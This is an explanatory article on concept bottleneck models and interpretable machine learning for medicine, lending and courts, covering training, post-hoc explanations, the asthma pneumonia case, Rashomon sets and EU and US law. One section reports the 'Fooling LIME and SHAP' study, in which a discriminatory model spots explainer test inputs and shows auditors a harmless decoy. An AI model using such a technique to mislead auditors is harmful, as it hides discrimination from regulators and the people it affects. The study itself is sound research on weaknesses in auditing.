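# Concept-based interpretable models for high-risk decisions: what they offer over black boxes and where they fall short

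## What is a concept-based model?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that makes its prediction through concepts, which are properties of a case that a person can name and check, such as "bone spurs visible" on a knee X-ray or "high instalment debt" in a loan application. Most image classifiers are instead black boxes. A large neural network, for example, turns the pixels of the X-ray into an arthritis grade through millions of arithmetic steps that nobody can follow. Researchers have proposed concept-based models for medicine, lending and criminal justice, where a wrong answer can do serious harm and the person who signs the decision may have to explain the basis for it.

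The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named and studied systematically in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept detector, usually a neural network, takes the raw input and scores each concept on a fixed list. A label predictor, often a weighted sum, turns those scores into the decision. The scores are the label predictor's only input, and this restriction is the bottleneck. If the list has ten concepts, the label predictor receives ten numbers, however many pixels an input image has.

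In symbols, x is the input, c the list of concept scores and y the decision. The detector is a function g and the label predictor a function f, so that

c = g(x) and y = f(c), or in one line y = f(g(x)).

For a yes-or-no concept, the score is normally a probability. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a description, such as "red", paired with the set of all objects that satisfy it. The score gⱼ(x) is then the probability that x belongs to the set for concept j.

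The design assumes that the concept values capture everything in the raw input that is relevant to the answer, which is often false. If the list of concepts omits something relevant, the model either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in the scores of other concepts, a fault known as leakage.

### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A model estimates the probability that a mole is a melanoma from three patterns that dermatologists look for through a magnifying lens: an irregular pigment network, streaks at the edge, and a blue-white veil. The detector scores each pattern in a photograph. The label predictor multiplies each score by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant called the bias.

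| | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Streaks | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Bias | | | −2.50 |
| Sum | | | −0.50 |

The logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the sum z into a probability. For z = −0.5 it gives about 0.38.

Now a doctor looks at the same mole, sees an obvious pigment network, and changes that score from 0.2 to 1. Its contribution rises from 0.40 to 2.00, which raises the sum from −0.5 to 1.1 and the probability to about 0.75. This is a correction (an "intervention" in the technical literature), in which a person changes a concept score and the model recomputes its decision without being retrained. If the clinic refers every patient whose probability is above 0.5, the correction changes the decision from "no" to "yes". The doctor can also calculate that the decision changes at a pigment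 network score of 0.45.

The doctor can see that streaks drove the original estimate, and that the veil contributed little, despite having the largest weight, because the detector found little sign of one. She can also see that the same rule applies to every patient. If she disagrees with the output, she can tell whether she objects to a score or a weight, and the engineers can fix the part at fault.

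She cannot see why the detector gave the pigment network 0.2, because the detector is itself an opaque neural network. Perhaps the photograph was blurred, or a hair lay across the lesion, but the table would look the same whatever the reason. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred works on CBMs, calls this "selective interpretability": the reasoning is visible from the concepts onward, but the step from pixels to concepts is not.

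Concepts still make a model easier to check. Barbiero and colleagues call a model interpretable to a user if the user, given the same inputs, would reach the same results. Checking this directly for a model that takes black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels would mean going through 2^100 (about 10^30) possible images. Three yes-or-no concepts have only eight combinations, which a dermatologist could go through in minutes. However, this checks only f, and its value depends on how accurate the scores from g are.

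Even the second part is readable only if it is simple. Linear label predictors are by far the most common kind in the literature that Knab and colleagues reviewed. But Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer neural network for their knee X-rays, which has no list of weights that a doctor could read off. The user of such a model can change a concept and see what happens to the grade. This supports statements such as "without the narrowed joint space, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis", but it doesn't provide a formula.

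Correcting a concept changes only a number inside the model, so the effect on the prediction may differ from the effect of changing the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might go along with arthritis without causing it. Entering the true value for swelling could then improve the predicted grade, even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis. Corrections can also be harder to make than in the melanoma example. In their model for identifying birds, the joint and sequential versions (explained below) pass on raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so no obvious number means "yes". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also corrected related concepts together, since a person who reports that a wing is red has also answered whether it is black.

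### Training the two parts

To build a CBM, developers need training cases that each include the input, the correct concept values, and the correct final answer. Koh and colleagues start from an ordinary neural network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and add a penalty when those units' values differ from the human labels. They compare three ways of training the resulting model.

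Independent training fits the detector and the label predictor separately, both on the human concept labels. The label predictor therefore learns from correct concept values but in use receives the detector's imperfect ones.

Sequential training fits the detector in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor on the detector's output. The label predictor can therefore adjust for the detector's weaknesses. If the detector is poor at spotting bone spurs, the label predictor can give them less weight.

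Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising a combined loss over all training cases i and concepts j:

Σᵢ [ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

Here L_Y measures the error in the final answer and L_C the error in a concept score. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the concept errors count. As λ approaches zero, the concept errors stop affecting training, and the model becomes an ordinary black box with a layer that has one unit per concept. Joint training becomes sequential training as λ grows without limit.

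λ controls how closely the learned scores match the concepts they are named after, and no single value is right for every task. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for birds, in each case looking for the best final accuracy among models that still predicted the concepts well. When they tried 0.01 on the knees, a user would still have seen familiar clinical terms, but the learned scores differed so much from the radiologists' concepts that correcting them to the true values made the predictions slightly worse.

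Researchers have not settled on one training method, and Knab and colleagues find both joint and sequential training in wide use. Joint training lets the concept detector and label predictor adapt to each other but makes leakage more likely. Sequential training reduces leakage, but a user's corrections can still have the wrong effect because the user does not know what values the detector typically produces. Independent training usually handles corrections best because its label predictor has learned from the same kind of values that a person would enter.

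### Explanations made afterwards

Another way to get reasons from a model is to keep the black box and explain it from outside. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's prediction that a separate method produces afterwards. This approach is attractive because an organisation that already owns a model that works well may not want to pay for a new one, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

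*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the black box's prediction for each copy. It then fits a short linear formula to those predictions, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and the user reads this formula as the explanation. This can be very useful, as when Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Yet the formula approximates the black box only near a single case, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge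 that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also gives each input feature a number for a single prediction. The method starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one by one, and records how much each changes the expected output. Because the order can matter, it averages these changes over all possible orders. The resulting numbers add up exactly to the difference between this prediction and the average output, though in practice software has to approximate them. Lundberg and Lee also state the case for simpler designs: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". The melanoma rule above is a simple model in this sense, but its detector is not.

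For images, the usual post-hoc explanation is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much a small change in it would affect the output. Kim and colleagues point out that each map covers only one picture, so anyone who wants a general conclusion must look through many, and that users can't control which concepts a map picks up. They also cite experiments in which networks with random weights produced maps much like those of the trained network. A bright patch over a mole shows only where the network responded, so the viewer has to guess whether it responded to the streaks or to the veil.

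Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) comes closest to a CBM, because it works with concepts. To test whether stripes affect how a network recognizes zebras, an analyst runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of internal activations. The direction that separates them is the concept activation vector. The analyst then measures the share of zebra pictures whose zebra score would rise if their activations were pushed slightly in that direction. Because any random collection of pictures also yields a vector, the analyst repeats the training, typically 500 times, and discards concepts whose results are unstable.

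Unlike a CBM, a probe lets the analyst choose any concept at any time, including one that nobody thought of when building the network. But the network may never have learned that concept. Koh and colleagues tested this by comparing CBMs with linear probes trained on standard networks. On the knee X-rays, the best probe had an average concept error of 0.68 (root mean square, on standardised scales), against about 0.53 for the CBMs. On the birds, it got about 9% of the attributes wrong, and the CBMs about 3%. Both approaches had the same concept labels to learn from, so if developers know beforehand which concepts doctors use, it seems wasteful to rely on a network learning them by itself. Even a probe that reliably detects bone spurs in the activations doesn't allow corrections, because it is unclear how anyone would alter those activations to change only the bone spurs.

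### Two close relatives

Prototype models also build the explanation into the prediction, but their prototypes have no names. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained a network that compares patches of a photograph with patches kept from training images, ten for each bird species, and adds up the similarities. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity to a stored clay-coloured sparrow's head was 3.954, and to a Brewer's sparrow's head 1.447. Training needed labels only for each bird's species, not for its parts, which saves a great deal of work. However, the reader sees two patches side by side and must work out whether they are alike in colour, shape or something else. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, still count prototypes as concepts, along with clusters of similar samples and fragments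 of text. CBMs in the original sense use the narrowest kind of concept, attributes that people define in advance.

Additive models calculate a separate contribution from each input variable and sum the contributions. They suit data whose columns already mean something, such as age or income, and so need no concept detector. The label predictor in the melanoma example is an additive model whose inputs are concept scores, and it is readable because there are only three. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that no user can be expected to follow a linear or additive model once hundreds of features contribute to a prediction. The same applies to a CBM with a very long list of concepts.

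### Who labels the concepts, and at what price

An ordinary classifier needs one label per training case. A CBM with m concepts needs m more, and the labels come from people.

The list of concepts in a working CBM depends on what was recorded and what occurred often enough to learn, as well as on what clinicians consider relevant. The knee data are an example. They come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients who had the disease or were at risk of it, and contain 36,369 observations of single knees from 4,172 patients. Two radiologists read each X-ray for the overall grade and for narrowing of the joint space, with a third settling certain disagreements, while a single radiologist judged everything else. Most of the 18 further features were assessed only if the patient had reached a threshold grade in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed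 earlier practice and filled in zeros, assuming that unassessed features were absent. This made the two lowest grades nearly impossible to distinguish using the concepts, so they merged those grades. They also dropped eight features that were absent in at least 95% of the training data, because the detector could not learn them and including them lowered accuracy. This left ten features.

The bird labels were cheaper and noisier. Each of 11,788 photographs was labelled for 312 yes-or-no attributes, which took about 3.7 million judgements. Each judgement came from a single online worker with no training in birds, and one worker would call a belly red where another would call it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, gave every bird of that species the same attributes, and kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. The cleaned labels therefore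 ignore differences between males and females of the same species, which can be large.

In an older face-recognition project, *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) needed at least 1,000 labelled examples for each of 65 attributes, and called this the main bottleneck in training. They paid online workers and kept only labels on which three people agreed. In a month they gathered over 125,000 labels for less than $5,000, or under four cents each. These labels answered simple questions, such as whether a person is smiling, and would cost more if they required a radiologist's opinion, for example on bone hardening at the inner edge of the shin bone.

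The expense of labelling concepts is partly justified. A doctor who is already looking at an X-ray can note a few more features with little extra effort, whereas a new training case may require an invasive procedure on a new patient. Concept labels can also reduce the number of cases needed. On the knee task, a sequentially trained CBM with about a quarter of the data performed as well as a standard network with all of it. There was no such saving on the bird task, so developers cannot count on it. Much recent work avoids the labelling by having language models write the list of concepts or by using an algorithm to find patterns that people name afterwards.

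### From attributes to bottlenecks

The two-stage idea predates its name. In the late 2000s, computer vision researchers called such properties "attributes". Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues (2012) trace a line of this work back to Ferrari and Zisserman's 2007 classifiers for colours and textures. Two projects from 2009 already had the structure of a CBM. In one, Kumar and colleagues scored faces for 65 traits such as age, hair colour and glasses, and a final classifier compared the scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. This cut the error rate on a standard benchmark by about 24% relative to the best earlier method.

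*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) uses attributes mainly to recognise kinds of animal for which a system has no training pictures, rather than to explain decisions to people. Its dataset contains over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and a table of how strongly people associate each kind with 85 attributes. A system that has learned to detect the attributes can recognise a new kind of animal from its row in the table alone.

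Neural networks trained to predict answers directly from pixels soon became more accurate than these systems, and researchers kept predicting attributes first mainly when examples were scarce. Around 2018, they returned to the approach for particular tasks, including diagnosing retinal disease. In 2020, Koh and colleagues added a general recipe for turning a modern network into a CBM, a comparison of the ways to train it, and the first close study of corrections.

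The field grew slowly at first. Knab and colleagues' survey includes two papers from 2020, two from 2021, 6 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. These counts come from a single survey, so they understate the total, but they show clear growth. More than 80% of the papers deal only with images, and the field has done far less with the tables and written records that lenders and courts rely on.

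## Why use one instead of a black box where errors are costly?

A hospital or lender that wants reasons for a model's predictions can keep a black box and attach a post-hoc explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against doing this when a mistake can harm someone's health or take away their freedom. Rudin's alternatives are mainly short rules and point scores calculated from tabular data. A CBM's label predictor can be a rule of this kind, but its concept detector is normally a neural network, so the argument supports CBMs only in part.

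### Why explanations must sometimes be wrong

Rudin treats a post-hoc explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the black box on every input, the organisation could discard the black box and use the explanation, which would be just as accurate and which people could read. If the black box is too complicated for that, the explanation must differ from it on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a loan officer cannot tell whether a given case is one of them.

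This argument is weaker against LIME, because LIME's formula has to hold only near a single case, and a simple formula can be very accurate over a small region. But the loan officer doesn't know how small that region is, and if an applicant asks what would happen with a much lower debt, that debt may fall outside it.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. All three are correlated in the American data that Rudin has worked with, so an explanation that relies on race could reproduce the predictions quite well. A defendant given that explanation would read that the model predicted an arrest "because they are black", although race was never an input. Rudin thinks journalists made this mistake when they analysed COMPAS, a commercial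 risk score used in American courts.

Other explanations are too incomplete to be much use. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look nearly the same because both mark the dog's edges. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which looks convincing even when the map for a wrong label would look just as good.

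A judge or doctor can more easily combine a model's output with what they know about a case if they can see how the output was calculated. For example, a judge may know that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests. With a point score, the judge can see whether the seriousness of the crime is already included and adjust for it if not, whereas with a black box the judge has to guess. Long input forms also introduce errors. If a clerk mistypes 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a wrong entry is hard to notice when nobody can follow its effect.

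Rudin concedes that post-hoc explanations can also reveal a model's faults. A network for reading chest X-rays was found to be picking up the word "portable" on the image, which described the X-ray machine, not the patient's lungs. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have revealed this, "or even an explainable model". LIME likewise exposed the text classifier that relied on the word "Posting". A developer looking for faults can test a suspicious explanation with further experiments, and finding one real fault can justify checking many wrong explanations. A patient or defendant receives a single explanation and can't run experiments, so the same error rate matters much more.

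### Biased models with harmless explanations

People can also make explanations misleading on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a hypothetical company that wants to use a discriminatory model but must first let a regulator test it. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real person's data. The company can therefore train a detector to recognise these inputs and give the regulator's software different answers from those that real people get.

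In symbols, the deceptive model e combines a biased model f with a harmless one, ψ:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise.

Slack and colleagues made f as biased as possible by having it predict high risk for American defendants from race alone and classify German loan applicants by gender alone. The harmless model used a decoy feature instead. For the defendants this was a made-up feature unrelated to race, and for the loan applicants it was the instalment rate as a percentage of income. They trained a random forest of 100 decision trees to tell real cases from altered ones. They built separate versions against LIME and SHAP, and tested them on the tenth of each dataset held out from training.

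| Data | Cases | Biased model decides by | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Agreement with biased model, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida defendants | 6,172 | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| US communities | 1,994 | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | 1,000 | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

"Misled" here means the explanation no longer ranked the sensitive feature first. The versions built against LIME made exactly the same decisions on real cases as the openly biased models. For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other feature zero before the attack. Afterward, it gave race zero and the decoy 0.42.

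SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the harmless model used two decoys in combination, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities. SHAP's numbers must add up to a fixed total, so when no single feature is decisive, the method divides the credit among several features, including race. Models built to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP, so a regulator who uses both has a better chance of detecting the bias. Proposed defences include *SHLIME* (2025).

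The experiment proves that a dishonest company could do this, but it gives no evidence that any company has. A regulator could have caught these particular models without any explanation by running them on real records and comparing the results for black and white defendants, since race alone decided the outcome. Still, the experiment undermines the practice of reading LIME or SHAP output and concluding that a model doesn't discriminate.

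Discrimination is harder to hide in a readable rule, because anyone could see a weight on race. A developer could still discriminate through a stand-in such as postcode, and Slack and colleagues cite legal scholars who found that correlated variables make bias hard to detect even in a fully transparent model. In a CBM, a dishonest developer could also train the score labelled "stable employment" to respond to something else, because the detector that produces the score is opaque.

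### The asthma rule

Honest developers can also end up with a dangerous model, and the standard example comes from a hospital project of the mid-1990s. Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), tell the story. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 86%, against 77% for logistic regression, which is a weighted sum like the melanoma rule. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 50%.)

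Another team member used a less accurate method that produced rules people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors decided that the pattern was probably real. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

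The researchers knew several ways to repair the neural network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received especially careful treatment, and the network would have recommended sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

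Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used an additive model that draws a curve for each feature and adds a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 85.7%, slightly above random forests (84.6%) and boosted trees (84.9%), two kinds of black box that combine many decision trees. The additive model too had learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got care sooner, and more of it.

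A doctor can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other terms. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, warns that deleting the asthma column before training does not solve the problem. The model can presumably learn much of the pattern from related columns, such as wheezing, and would then be harder to correct. Caruana also points out that the pattern is wrong only for some purposes. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under current treatment should keep it.

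The asthma case is strong evidence that high accuracy on past data can hide a lethal mistake. The test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients, so the asthma pattern raised the model's score, and correcting it would, if anything, have lowered the score. More testing on those records would therefore not have revealed the mistake.

The asthma case is weaker evidence on some other points. Nobody showed directly that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern. The researchers inferred it because simpler methods had, which is a reasonable guess. The readable model itself made the mistake, and a person had to read the rule and object to it. The asthma error was easy to spot, but the model also treated chest pain as protective, which a tired reviewer might have missed. When Caruana and colleagues applied the same method to hospital readmissions, with 3,956 features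 per patient, the model was too large to go through in full, so they showed the six most important terms for each of three patients.

In the pneumonia project, reading a less accurate model made the researchers suspicious of the most accurate one. An organisation could likewise train a readable model alongside its black box and use it only to look for strange patterns in the data. That would catch some mistakes, though the black box might have learned others that the readable model did not.

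### Many models, similar accuracy

People accept black boxes mostly because they expect them to be more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and gives a mathematical reason why they often don't. Many datasets can be fit by a large number of models with nearly the same accuracy. If that set of models is large and varied enough, some are probably simple.

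The statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into something that researchers can measure. Take a class F of possible models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L(f) be the error of model f on the training data, and let f* be the model with the lowest error. The Rashomon set contains every model that comes within a tolerance θ of the best:

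R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

If θ = 0.05 and the best model misclassifies 20% of cases, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 25%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to this set.

Suppose every complicated model has a simple neighbour with nearly the same outputs, and small changes in a model's outputs cause only small changes in its error. Then every good complicated model has a simple neighbour that is nearly as good. Complicated models that are far apart have different simple neighbours, so the larger and more spread out the set of good models is, the more simple ones it must contain.

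Semenova and colleagues also give an artificial example with 100,000 models, 1% of which are good. They assume that the "simple" models are a random selection from the full set. Then 526 simple models are enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best simple model will be about as accurate as the best model overall. If only 0.1% of the models are good, it takes 5,156. The researchers acknowledge that real simple models are not a random selection, so these numbers are only illustrative.

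They tested the theory on 38 public datasets, nearly all of them tables, by drawing 250,000 random decision trees for each training run and estimating what share were good. Where the share was relatively large, which meant about 10⁻³⁷ per cent of all possible trees, five standard algorithms of very different complexity performed within about 5 percentage points of one another. The algorithms sometimes also performed similarly when the measured share was small. Even so, the result suggests an easy test for developers, who can run several ordinary algorithms on their data and, if all do about equally well, look for a readable model that matches them.

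*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven kinds of model on loan data from the American credit-scoring company FICO. Their AUCs ranged from 75.7% to 80.6%. A readable additive model scored highest, though its lead was smaller than the margin of error. The models performed similarly but relied on the inputs to different degrees. Scrambling one input, an external estimate of the applicant's risk, increased the error of the boosted trees by 18% and that of the additive model by 1%.

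This limits what post-hoc explanations can show, since even a perfectly faithful account of the boosted trees would describe only one of several equally good ways to predict default. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns business researchers against treating such an account as a finding about the world. The warning also applies to readable models, since an applicant who reads the additive model's rule learns why this lender refused the loan but little about what causes people to default.

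*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) attributes the abundance of good models to outcomes that depend partly on chance. For example, whether a borrower defaults depends on illnesses and layoffs that application forms don't record. A complicated model tends to fit chance patterns in such data and then do badly on new cases, so developers have to use simpler models. Good models make up a larger share of these simpler models, a pattern the paper found for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets.

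The argument weakens when the input almost determines the answer but the relationship between them is complicated, as with photographs. A clear picture of a sparrow settles the species, but no short formula connects the pixels with the name. Semenova and colleagues caution that their decision trees may be a poor proxy for other models on image data. Rudin and colleagues accept that certain neural networks are the clear choice for images and text. They also allow exceptions to their preference for readable models, such as when a system finds lesions in medical images without making errors. Researchers have only begun to measure the effect for images. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduced the first method for doing so, which covers only networks that compare parts of images with stored prototypes.

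A CBM that scores ten concepts in each knee X-ray turns the images into a table with ten columns, and the reasons for expecting a simple, accurate label predictor apply to this table as they do to loan data. They don't apply to the step from pixels to concepts, and they don't guarantee that the ten columns contain everything in the X-ray that matters.

Even where a good readable model exists, finding it can take a lot of computation and expertise. Rudin describes a typical method that scores each rule by adding its error rate to a penalty for each condition, then looks for the rule with the lowest score. With a penalty of 0.01, the method adds a condition only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible rule could take longer than the age of the universe, though newer algorithms that skip rules that cannot be the best can finish in minutes on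 many datasets. Someone who knows the field must also decide what counts as readable, and many organisations have no such analyst. Rudin argues that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a hospital or a court.

The extra work can be worthwhile because reading a model can expose errors in the data. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Much larger improvements came from reading the models, then finding and correcting errors in the data. This is one researcher's experience on one project, but the pneumonia model revealed similar problems. Caruana and colleagues noticed its odd curve for heart rate and discovered that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant "normal or not measured".

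### What the law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, according to *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a report by the technology-law society SCL. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025), on 27 February 2025 under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

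The explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The central passage, quoted by the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, requires a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

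The judgment does not require a lender to use a readable model. The Court accepted that it may be enough to tell applicants how far different personal data would have changed the result, and a lender can work that out for a black box by varying the inputs. But the words "actually applied" create a risk for anyone who relies on LIME or SHAP, because an explanation that names the wrong factors describes a procedure the lender did not apply. A lender with an additive rule avoids this risk because the terms of the rule are the procedure.

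The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and many uses in medicine and the courts. Article 13 requires that a system be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires that human supervisors be able to understand the system's limits and override it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to credit scoring, but not to a diagnostic tool that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

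Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, read the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as favouring transparency by design over explanations added afterwards. That is a fair reading of the Act's direction, but its wording leaves developers free to choose the type of model, and a black box with good documentation and a usable explanation could comply.

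The Act as adopted in 2024 said all three articles would apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from a year later to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, to as late as December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second.

American law gives software makers an incentive, but not a duty, to let clinicians see the basis for a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. A readable risk score calculated from a patient's records may qualify. A CBM that reads X-rays can't, however clear its concepts,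 because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. A black box that doesn't qualify is still legal, but its maker must meet the requirements for medical devices.

None of these laws requires an interpretable model. Rudin has proposed two that would come closer. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The second, milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The second seems easier to enforce, since a regulator can check a reported figure but can hardly prove that no interpretable model is equally accurate. Rudin sees a need for such rules because companies that sell predictions profit from secrecy, while a prisoner or patient suffers the consequences of a mistake. Rudin admits that the first rule, if applied too broadly,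 could drive companies away from work that would benefit the public.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) objects in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine has never demanded this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They trust these drugs because studies and long experience show that they help. Doctors have also often given treatments that had a convincing theory behind them but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that regulators should require proof that a system is accurate for a defined task, and that insisting on explanations could harm patients if it makes systems less accurate.

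A large Swedish trial provides an example of such proof. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists working with the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, where two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. False alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, although that difference could have been due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

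Screening with AI therefore found cancer in about seven more of every 100 women who had it. The system is a neural network, and nobody can follow how it gets from the pixels to a score. A health service that rejected it for that reason would detect those cancers later. Anyone who opposes all use of black boxes in high-stakes medicine has to explain why that delay would be justified.

One reply is that the trial compared AI support only with no AI support. It shows that this black box is better than no AI, but not whether a concept-based system could have done as well. Rudin's stricter proposal would have banned the Swedish system only if somebody had produced an equally accurate readable one. On that reading, Rudin and London disagree much less than their titles suggest. They disagree only when the readable model is less accurate, and how often that happens has to be measured.

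A second reply to London is that accuracy on held-out patients doesn't prove a model is safe to use. The pneumonia network had excellent accuracy on such patients and would have been dangerous in use. London can rightly answer that it had never been tested for deciding whom to send home, and that a proper trial would have exposed the problem. But the trial would have exposed it through the deaths of asthma patients, while reading the rule put no patients at risk. And if the affected group were small, researchers might have seen better results on average and missed the harm.

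Trials are also slow and expensive, and each one tests a particular system in particular hospitals. Unlike an aspirin tablet, which is the same everywhere, a model can fail when a clinic buys a new X-ray machine. A radiologist who can see the concept scores may notice that the model has suddenly started detecting "bone spurs" in every patient. This advantage is limited, because a hospital can also monitor a black box by comparing its outputs with later diagnoses, and readable concepts are not automatically reliable. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists five common weaknesses of CBMs trained on human concept labels, including that small changes to an image can alter the predicted concepts. A CBM therefore needs the same clinical testing that London asks of a black box.

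London's argument is strongest in medicine, where doctor and patient want the same result and can usually find out later whether the diagnosis was right. In lending, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't fully measure its errors. The applicant also has an interest in contesting the decision, and a right under the GDPR to the reasons for it, however accurate the bank's model is on average.

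## How can a model decide by weighing arguments for and against?

Some concept-based models treat each concept as an argument for or against a decision and calculate which side is stronger. For example, a loan model might count high instalment debt as an argument for refusal and a long record of on-time payments as an argument against it. Supporters expect people to understand such decisions more easily and to contest wrong ones more effectively.

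### Which arguments stand

The methods come from computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents information as arguments and relations between them. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) surveys how researchers have used it to explain AI systems. The starting point is a 1995 definition by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, which ignores the content of the arguments and keeps only a list of them and a record of which ones attack which.

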